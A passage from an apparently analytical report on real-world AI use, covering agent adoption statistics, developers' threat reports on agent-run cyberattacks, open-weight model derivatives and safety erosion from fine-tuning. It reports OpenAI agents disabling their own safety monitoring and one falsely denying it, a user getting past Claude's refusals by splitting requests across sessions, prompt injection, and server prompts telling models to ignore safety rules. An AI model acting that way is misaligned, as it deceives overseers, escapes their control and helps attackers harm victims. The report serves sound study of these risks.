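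Anthropic found that people who had joined Claude.ai at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with Claude and much less likely to delegate it entirely. They also succeeded more often. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two cover different people using different products, and disappointed users had presumably left. But it does make it risky to assume that familiarity always leads to delegation.

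Anthropic can see much less of the agents that other companies build on its API. It examined 998,481 individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, which is probably an overestimate because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

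Anthropic concludes that pre-deployment evaluations can't fully characterise an agent's autonomy, because it depends on the user and the product as well as the model. A tester can measure how long a model is able to work alone, but not how often people will let it or whether they will be watching, because that depends on habits they form after release.

Agents become harder to monitor as they produce more work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have built tools to monitor the agents in response. An AI company is not a typical employer, but any office that runs this many agents would face the same limit.

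### Evidence from OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's figures also show a shift from chat to agents, and how uneven it has been. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, which people increasingly use for work other than coding. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The table compares three groups over the 28 days to 11 June. Output tokens are the small units of text a model produces.

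| Group | Used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People on personal plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People on company plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Only a small share of individual users had adopted agents, but agents already produced most of the text on company plans. Agents write a lot per task, so their share of the text overstates their share of tasks. Even so, a developer that weights its safety results by users will get a very different overall rate from one that weights them by output.

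People are also giving Codex larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of its individual users made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. It would rise somewhat if people simply sent more requests, but that seems unlikely to account for a twelvefold increase. However, about 64% of individual users never had two agents working at once during the week studied, whereas nearly 29% of OpenAI's own staff had at least five running together at some point.

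By June 2026, people doing knowledge work other than software development made up about 20% of Codex's users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). OpenAI reports that the number of weekly business users had grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering since February. But legal use started from almost nothing. In the data from Johnston and colleagues, Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal user's output tokens.

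Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few labs hold most of the data on real use, and that these labs' published analyses often address questions the labs chose themselves. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's usage data, but its staff still collected the data.

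### Failures that come with agents

A chatbot can suggest a command that would wipe a folder, but a person has to run it, whereas an agent can run the command itself. In the Cowork announcement, Anthropic warns that Claude can delete local files if told to, and that it might misinterpret an instruction. Anthropic also warns of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text, for example in a web page, to change what the agent does. A chatbot that reads web pages is also vulnerable, but the immediate result is a bad answer. An agent with access to someone's files or email can act on the planted text before the person has seen it.

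Agents can also exceed their authority while pursuing an ordinary task. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases are too few to show how common such behaviour is, but a test of written answers can't detect this kind of failure, because a model without tools can't switch off monitoring.

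Developers began testing for some of these failures before most of the growth in agent use. In January 2025, OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, covered harmful tasks, mistaken actions and prompt injection. Tests for other failures came later. By November 2025, seven months after OpenAI first released Codex, the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, also reported how well the model avoided destroying a user's data.

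## Malicious use in developers' threat reports

Criminals and intelligence services have also moved from chat to agents, at least in the cases that AI developers publish. Most public evidence of this comes from *threat reports*, in which a developer describes accounts it banned for misusing its models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, an investigation starts when a detection tool, an employee, an outside partner or a public source points to suspicious activity. Investigators then look at what the account holder was doing and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind the account. A published case may cover one account or a group of linked ones.

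OpenAI began publishing these reports in early 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in March 2025. Google's group also uses evidence from break-ins that its security firm, Mandiant, investigates for the victims.

### From writing text to running intrusions

In the early cases, AI mostly helped people write. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes propaganda campaigns that gained no significant audience from using OpenAI's services. One Israeli operation used AI to write articles and comments and to invent people to post them, according to Michigan Public (2024). Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that all the operations mixed AI text with human writing. In his view, AI didn't solve their main problem, which was getting the material to people in a credible way.

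By June 2025, the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included job scams and cyber threats as well as propaganda. Two months later, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to automate nearly every part of a series of extortion attacks. The report's chapter on fraud describes criminals using AI to profile victims, power a shop for stolen payment cards and run a romance-scam bot.

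In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out most of the intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, AI either carried out the attack or coordinated other agents that did, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Google also reported similar cases in September. In one, described by CyberInsider, a criminal used several agents to build and launch a large password-theft campaign in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, again reports attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

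Influence operations have changed much less. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. People could already have done this with ChatGPT in 2024.

### Four landmark cases

The table describes the extortion and espionage cases from 2025 and two cases from Anthropic's 2026 report. Details of the extortion case come from Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) and from brainai-pro.pages.dev's *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), a summary of The Verge's coverage.

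| Case | Actor | Targets | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | An unnamed criminal | 17 organisations, including healthcare, emergency services and government | Nearly every stage, including choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to demand |
| Espionage, November 2025 | A suspected state-sponsored group | Government and critical infrastructure in several countries | Up to 90% of the tactical steps |
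| Espionage, September 2026 | Russian speakers with apparent links to the state | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Much of the work from phishing to sorting stolen data, and rebuilding malware that security products had detected |
| Theft of political data, September 2026 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, of which at least 14 suffered a break-in | Searching for weaknesses, writing attack tools and building a search engine for stolen personal records |

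The 90% figure, which comes from Anthropic as reported by AI CERTs, is less striking than it sounds because Claude performs a similar share of the steps in ordinary use. Each prompt to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average. If each prompt and each action counts as one step, Claude performs ten of every eleven steps, or about 91%. It is still surprising that spies could delegate an intrusion about as fully as a programmer delegates a repair. The share of steps is also weak evidence of who made the important decisions.

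Outside researchers have urged caution about the November 2025 account because, as AI CERTs notes, it has had little independent validation. In June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave the group in that account the highest possible score on Anthropic's new risk scale. They argued that the group's attack techniques were fairly ordinary but that its use of an agent to chain them together was new. This clarifies Anthropic's claim but doesn't validate it independently, because the analysis and the scale both come from Anthropic.

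Some later cases have better outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft separately reported on a method the Russian-speaking group used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic investigated a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group of outside investigators, who also confirmed the identities of the people involved.

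Anthropic usually gives less detail about how it noticed a case. For many of the influence and weapons cases, it mentions only its internal detections or investigations. One exception is a network of about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency. The sites' coordination became visible when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

### Whether the operations are new

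OpenAI has mostly argued that attackers add AI to what they already do. Its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described actors using AI to make existing work more efficient instead of designing new work around it. OpenAI also saw no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).

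Google came to a different conclusion a month later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase", in which attackers deployed malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. Three months after that, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again emphasised productivity gains in familiar work, such as researching targets and writing malware. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about.

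If "new" means a new method of attack, the published cases mostly support OpenAI. Even Anthropic, which describes some of the most autonomous operations, says that none of the cyber cases in its 2026 report used an entirely novel technique. Attackers still used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. Some of the flaws they found were new, such as the previously undocumented weakness that the French-speaking activist used to take over at least four websites. But skilled attackers were looking for such flaws long before they had AI.

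The case for novelty is stronger when we consider how much labour the agents saved. The activist ran agents against dozens of organisations and built a searchable database of tens of millions of stolen records, which would previously have taken a team. The Russian-speaking group had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise a tool, and this rebuilding could remove that advantage. I would call that a new kind of operation, even though each step has been done before.

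Influence operations provide the best evidence for OpenAI's view. Its latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes a Russian campaign built around a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Yet OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 for impact, higher than any other operation it had disrupted.

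In Anthropic's influence cases, distribution was still the main obstacle two years after Nimmo had described it. Most of the content drew little or no genuine interest, and the widest audiences came through state broadcasters.

A familiar crime can still be a new category of use for safety testers to cover. Asking a model to write a piece of malware shows whether it will help with one stage of an attack, but not whether an agent will carry on through an intrusion that lasts several hours, when many of the individual steps look like routine system administration.

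In one of Anthropic's Iranian cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A tester who tried only the open requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate and missed the way the user got help. Similarly, Claude refused when makers of surveillance software explicitly asked it to profile people, but it often helped them build tools for doing so.

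Landmark cases are also a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, but mostly to prepare for attacks:

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
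| Moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

The most common techniques changed little over the year, so access to an agent didn't lead most offenders to let it run an intrusion. Someone who read only the case studies could easily think it did.

### Why the cases don't measure a trend

The number of published cases depends on three things. If M is the number of malicious operations on a developer's models, s is the share it detects and q is the share of detected operations it publishes, then

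published cases = M × s × q

Suppose there are 1,000 malicious operations a year, and a developer detects 10% of them and publishes one in ten of those, or ten cases. If its detectors catch 20% the following year, it will publish 20 cases, even if the number of operations hasn't changed. Readers see only the number of published cases, so they can't distinguish this from a year in which operations doubled.

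Detection can also change what the typical offender looks like. Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Changes in detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk account, relative to a lower-risk one, grew about 2.5-fold between the two halves. That seems like a lot in six months, so I suspect some of the rise is real. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and agents that work inside a network probably leave more detail than someone asking for a script.

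The researchers also point to an increase in activity inside victims' networks, but it was modest. Searches for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. The risk scale gives some of this activity extra weight, so the two findings aren't fully independent. Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the highest-risk actors, so its next sample may contain more of them even if offenders' behavior doesn't change.

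Some misuse never reaches developers' detectors. The activist worked entirely through stolen API keys, which mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a national surveillance system that then ran on local models, where Anthropic couldn't see or stop it. People who run downloaded models from the start leave the developer no record of their use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that others use several companies' models for different parts of the same operation. Each company may then see only part of the operation, and adding up the companies' cases could count it twice.

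The categories also change between reports. In 2026, Anthropic added a category for conventional weapons software, with cases that include guided rockets and drone swarms. It says it has identified this new kind of misuse since November 2025. Weapons engineers may have started using Claude around then, or Anthropic may have started detecting engineers who were already using it. The company has launched new classifiers for weapons work, so the number of such cases could rise again for that reason alone.

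Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing cases for their novelty will tend to make misuse look more advanced in each report than in the last, even if most offenders keep using the same methods.

The companies also emphasise different crimes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mainly presents cases of scams and covert influence, whereas Anthropic's 2026 report opens with a long series of cyberattacks. The companies may attract different offenders, or their investigators may look for different things. Developers also have commercial reasons to be selective about the cases they publish, since a dramatic case can advertise a powerful model and a vigilant company, while a case they missed for months is embarrassing.

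Incident databases can draw on developers' own reports, so they don't necessarily provide an independent check. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is based on coverage of Google's September report. Anyone who used the monitor to confirm the trend Google reported would partly be counting Google's own cases again.

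Finally, none of the reports gives a total number of users or tasks to compare the malicious ones with. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, so the 56.1% is a share of the accounts studied and doesn't measure how common malicious use is. If all use of Claude grew fivefold while malicious use doubled, there would be more victims, but malicious use would be a smaller share of all use.

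John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker probably now uses AI in some way. If he is right, counting "attacks involving AI" may now be less useful than measuring how much of each attack the AI carries out.

### Figures that would help

A developer could start by publishing, for each type of misuse, how many operations it detected and how many it chose to describe. It would also need to publish the total number of accounts and tasks in the same period, counting chat and agent use separately. Readers could then calculate rates of detected misuse that don't depend on which cases the developer chose to describe, but a rise in those rates could still reflect better detection.

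The developer could deal with that by running the same detector on samples from both periods. Appel and colleagues did this for ordinary use when they checked the rise in automation. Malicious use is much rarer, so the samples would have to be very large, and people would need to check the results for false alarms.

Outside tips could help estimate how much the detectors miss. Suppose a developer's own systems find 200 operations in a year, outside investigators report 50, and ten are on both lists. The systems found ten of the investigators' 50, or 20%. If they found the same share of all operations, the total would be about 1,000. This assumes that the two lists are independent, but careless offenders are probably easier for everyone to find, so the real total would be higher.

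Another approach is to start with the victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. Firms like Mandiant could report the share of break-ins in which they found evidence of AI. That share would include attacks that used stolen access or downloaded models, but it would still be an undercount because a phishing email or a piece of malware often looks much the same whether or not a model wrote it.

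## Open-weight models after release

Developers can publish usage studies and threat reports because their models run on the developers' own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download them, run the model on other computers and alter it.

When other people run an open-weight model, its developer can't see what users ask, who they are, or what a business has written in its system prompt. The developer may not know which model is answering, because people fine-tune models, merge the weights of several into one, or compress a model so that it fits on a laptop. Without conversations to sample, the developer can't estimate how common each use is, and once somebody has altered the weights, the failure rates from the developer's own tests may be wrong.

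### From Qwen's model card to its derivatives

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. Its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, now includes a Qwen4 collection. Models on Hugging Face usually come with a *model card*, on which the developer describes the model and may report test results. Anyone who uploads an altered version writes a new card, which has an optional field for naming the parent model.

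A model derived from Alibaba's Qwen can end up distributed under a name that doesn't mention Qwen. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a small Qwen model on the output of its own R1 model and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to establish whether one model descends from another, lists 21 further models derived from DeepSeek's version in its collection. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, offers DeepSeek's version as "deepseek-r1:1.5b". Someone who installs it may not know that it began as Qwen, and Alibaba's tests of the original model don't cover DeepSeek's version.

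Chains of derived models can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM model over five generations. Most use stays closer to the original, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations away from their source.

Counts of Qwen's derivatives and downloads vary. In August 2026, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448. Alibaba also claimed 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion in 2026. CCPIT, a Chinese trade body, explains that Alibaba's total is cumulative and includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Even by Hugging Face's lower count, Qwen is far ahead of Google, which had 418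 million downloads there in 2026, and Meta, which makes Llama and had 227 million.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

None of these figures measures use. A download is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. Derivative counts depend on uploaders naming the parent model, and they miss versions that companies keep private. Lambert and Brand also leave out copies that people have only repackaged to run locally, which is sensible for counting new models but excludes many of the files that people run at home.

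### Role-play on OpenRouter

The service OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of open and closed models, so its records show how some people use open models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from these records, counting both the text models read and the text they wrote. Open models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Role-play made up about 52% of open-model use and programming 15% to 20%.

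The role-play figure is far higher than the 0.4% of ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified as games and role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play because they are easier to customise and often have weaker content filters. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusual. Closed models handled about 42% of role-play tokens on the service in late 2025, which implies that role-play made up very roughly a fifth of closed-model use there.

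Counting tokens also favours long conversations. A chat program typically sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If every exchange adds 300 tokens, a role-play of 50 exchanges uses

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 382,500 tokens,

whereas 50 separate questions of the same length use 15,000. Programming benefits from the same effect, since its prompts are often very long. The share of people who role-play with open models could therefore be much smaller than 52%.

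OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier over the start of about 0.25% of prompts, taken from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The researchers never saw the prompts themselves. The categories are consistent only from May 2025, so the study can't show whether role-play was already dominant before then. It also doesn't cover models that people run themselves, which are often small. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they got access to the data through OpenRouter.

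### Scans of self-hosted servers

Some self-hosted models are accidentally exposed to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting, or installing it in a common way, can let anyone on the internet send it requests without a password. Researchers can find these servers by contacting internet addresses and checking which ones reply as Ollama would.

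*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so the large totals are a poor guide to how many servers are running at once.

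The scans and OpenRouter's data differ sharply on how common Meta's Llama models are. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, at least among the ten most used models. On the servers that Xu and colleagues scanned, four of the ten most common models were versions of Llama. The scan counts installed models, whether or not anyone still uses them, while OpenRouter measures use, and its customers can switch to a newer model in seconds. Anyone relying on OpenRouter alone would conclude that Llama's safety no longer matters much.

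Most servers also seem to run a different file from the one the developer released. SentinelLABS found that heavily compressed 4-bit versions made up 72% of the formats it observed, while the 16-bit formats in which developers usually publish their models made up 19%. Compression doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, but testing the original doesn't establish whether the compressed version is as safe.

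About 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, meaning the installed models could use tools, though their owners may not have connected any. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers whose system prompts told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only some of the prompts.

Scans over-represent careless owners, because a properly protected server, such as a hospital's, will never appear in one. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's default port, the numbered channel on which it normally receives requests, but Censys' *Ollama Drama* found over 25% of exposed servers on other ports. Neither large scan recorded what people asked the models. SentinelLABS is part of a security company, which has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

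Xu and colleagues found good evidence that owners rarely update what they have installed. For each of five security flaws in Ollama, they tracked the addresses running a vulnerable version. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Many others had disappeared, and some of those may have upgraded and moved to a new address. The study measured updates to Ollama, not to the models, but a developer that released a safer model could hardly count on existing users to switch.

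### Models altered to refuse less

Some people alter open-weight models to remove refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 of these altered models, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Roughly three in ten came from Qwen, and a similar share came from Llama. The number of new altered models rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025.

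Copying makes these models hard to withdraw. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files. 10a Labs says copies of that account's 936 models persist elsewhere. That seems likely, although the researchers finished collecting data before the account disappeared.

They also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. They classed 25% as openly malicious and the rest, including general chatbots and cybersecurity tools, as ambiguous. Only 92 projects, under 6%, were for adult role-play or stories, although role-play of all kinds dominates open-model use on OpenRouter. A few popular services could account for most of that use while adding little to a count of projects.

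The search relied largely on keywords, so it found models that their makers advertise as lacking refusals. It would miss a model whose refusals a company had quietly weakened for its own product. GPT-5 sorted the results, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The survey also counted projects and model pages, many of which may have almost no users.

### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

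A business that fine-tunes a model for customer service may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless training data can erode safety training. Refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers adjusts those weights to make such answers more likely, and if none of the examples is a refusal, nothing in the new training preserves refusals.

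Nghiem and colleagues found in 2026 that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models more prone to sycophancy (summarised in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Training a model to behave harmfully on one narrow topic can also make it behave harmfully on others. After Dickson (2025) trained nine open models to write insecure code, they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07% before the training.

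Kaplan's own experiments included training on harmless data. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on correct medical advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, or about seven of the 35 requests in the test. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers. After the same training, its refusal rate fell by 31 points with reasoning switched off and by 9 points with reasoning on. The 9-point drop was within the noise.

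Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, and a second scorer, another AI model, did not fully support them. On its scale of 1 to 7, Qwen's score fell slightly after the harmless training, but Llama's rose by 0.46 points. Some of Llama's new answers may have neither refused nor given any real help. The results still give a business good reason to test its own version, but they don't establish how much safety a typical harmless fine-tune removes.

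### Kaplan's test for changed dispositions

Kaplan's main aim was to measure *disposition drift*, his term for changes in a model's *disposition*, or its stable tendency to behave in certain ways. Disposition drift is a model change, not usage drift, because it happens in the model itself.

Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers to create changes of known strength. Qwen's training sets ranged from 0% to 100% harmful in eleven steps, and Llama's were 0%, 75%, 90% and 100% harmful. Kaplan compared each harmful version only with the version of the same model fine-tuned on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

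The self-interest test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require. Another 30 questions test whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the remaining items are the 35 harmful requests. Each model answers everything twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On self-interest, the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce.

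The smallest change the test can reliably detect depends on the standard error, a measure of random variation in the result:

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

A difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding 0.84 sets the detection limit at 2.8 standard errors, and a real change of that size has an 80% chance of being significant. On self-interest, the limit was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning and between 6.5 and 11 for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving a limit takes four times as many questions.

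The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers on self-interest moved, in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice alone.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

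Qwen gave steadily worse answers with reasoning off as the share of harmful training data rose. The same weights looked unaffected with reasoning on until that share reached 90%. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide about four-fifths of the change when 75% of the data was harmful.

A result of "no change" therefore rules out less than it seems to. At 75% harmful, with reasoning on, Kaplan could rule out a change of more than about 3 points on these self-interest questions, though that bound leaves out variation of up to 3 points between servers. The result did not apply to the model with reasoning off, where the fall was 30 points. At 25% harmful, with reasoning off, the test could neither confirm a change nor rule out one of 5 points.

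Whoever downloads a model chooses its reasoning setting, and switching reasoning off saves time and money. A model could pass its safety test with reasoning on and then behave worse when people run it with reasoning off, even if its weights and uses have not changed.

Kaplan tested only two small models and did only one run for most training mixtures. The questions also look like test questions, which a more capable model might recognise and answer differently. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

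### What openness gives and what it removes

Kaplan's study is an argument for open weights because he could retrain the models on harmful advice and read their internal activity, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research among the benefits of openness, along with spreading power more widely.

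Openness also protects private data. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and never send patients' notes to another company. If it keeps the same file and settings, it knows the model hasn't changed, whereas a provider may update a hosted model without changing its name. If the hospital's error rate then rises, it can look for the cause in how staff use the model.

The main thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to withdraw the model. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, which it could not have done if other people had held copies. The developer also can't monitor use centrally, so a criminal gets the same privacy as a hospital. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children.

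The same report describes technical safeguards for open models as immature, but finds some promise in removing harmful topics from the original training data. A model that never learned about a dangerous topic is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse requests about it. But developers must know in advance which topics to remove, and the method offers little protection against harms like emotional dependence, which can develop through ordinary conversation.

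How much it matters that developers can't recall an open-weight model depends largely on the worst thing the model could help someone do. For a small model that summarises documents, the benefits of openness probably outweigh this drawback. That becomes harder to argue as open models improve, and the Singapore Consensus puts the best of them only several months behind the leading closed models.

### Substitutes for central monitoring

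Better records of which models were derived from which would help a developer that discovers a fault find the models that may have inherited it, though they wouldn't show how people use those models. Existing records depend on what uploaders report, and 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model for 6.3% of the entries in its survey. A technical test of whether one model derives from another could fill some gaps, although *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* also relied on uploaders' reports for its examples of related models.

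Hosting platforms could supply part of that information. Companies that run open models for customers handle the prompts, so they could publish the share of each kind of use for each model, counted by people as well as by tokens. Monitoring hosted models is difficult in its own ways, and it would miss models on private machines. Cloud companies could also warn customers whose servers are open to the internet. Ten cloud companies accounted for 47% of the exposure that Xu and colleagues recorded. Hugging Face could report how often people download models altered to refuse less, which the 10a Labs survey doesn't show.

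Independent testers could concentrate on popular derivatives. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so a manageable programme could cover about half of downloads. The checks might resemble those in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which gave 14 published models 20 harmful requests each and looked for signs of altered safety training in their internal activity. Two models that had supposedly undergone the same alteration showed different internal signs, so a detector built around one could miss the other. Popularity is also a poor guide to danger, because a criminal needs only one copy of an obscure model.

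Before release, a developer can alter its model as an attacker would and measure what the result can do. The Singapore Consensus describes this testing as necessary for judging the worst case. The tests can show how capable a model becomes once its refusals are removed, but not how many people will remove them or what they will then ask for.

The developer could also run a few ordinary fine-tunes, such as for customer service or medical advice, and publish how far refusals fall with reasoning on and off. This would cost little compared with training the model. A business could use the results to decide what to check before offering customers its own version, for which it may become legally responsible.

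## How well new uses were predicted

Developers have published guesses about how people will use their language models since at least 2019, and the early ones are now old enough to check. OpenAI's lists mostly name the right kinds of use, but are much weaker on how common each use would become and exactly what people would do.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write a coherent page, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) expected such models to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and better speech recognition. It listed possible abuses, including misleading news articles, online impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, automated spam and phishing, and "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

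The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), listed code completion, game stories and better search as possible uses. It listed fraudulent student essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes among the possible harms. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with GPT-4 in 2023, listed twelve areas of risk instead of uses, including disinformation, weapons, cybersecurity and overreliance.

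| Prediction | First listed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 2019 | Arrived within two years as commercial products |
| Dialogue agents | 2019 | Arrived; ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025 |
| Better speech recognition | 2019 | Arrived, though mainly through models trained on audio |
| Spam and phishing | 2019 | Arrived |
| Fake news and social media posts | 2019 | Arrived, but most published campaigns found small audiences |
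| Code completion | 2020 | Arrived, then grew into agents that do whole programming tasks |
| Fraudulent student essays | 2020 | Arrived |
| Abuse of legal and governmental processes | 2020 | Too vague to score |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2023 | Arrived; by late 2025 an agent was running most steps of an intrusion |

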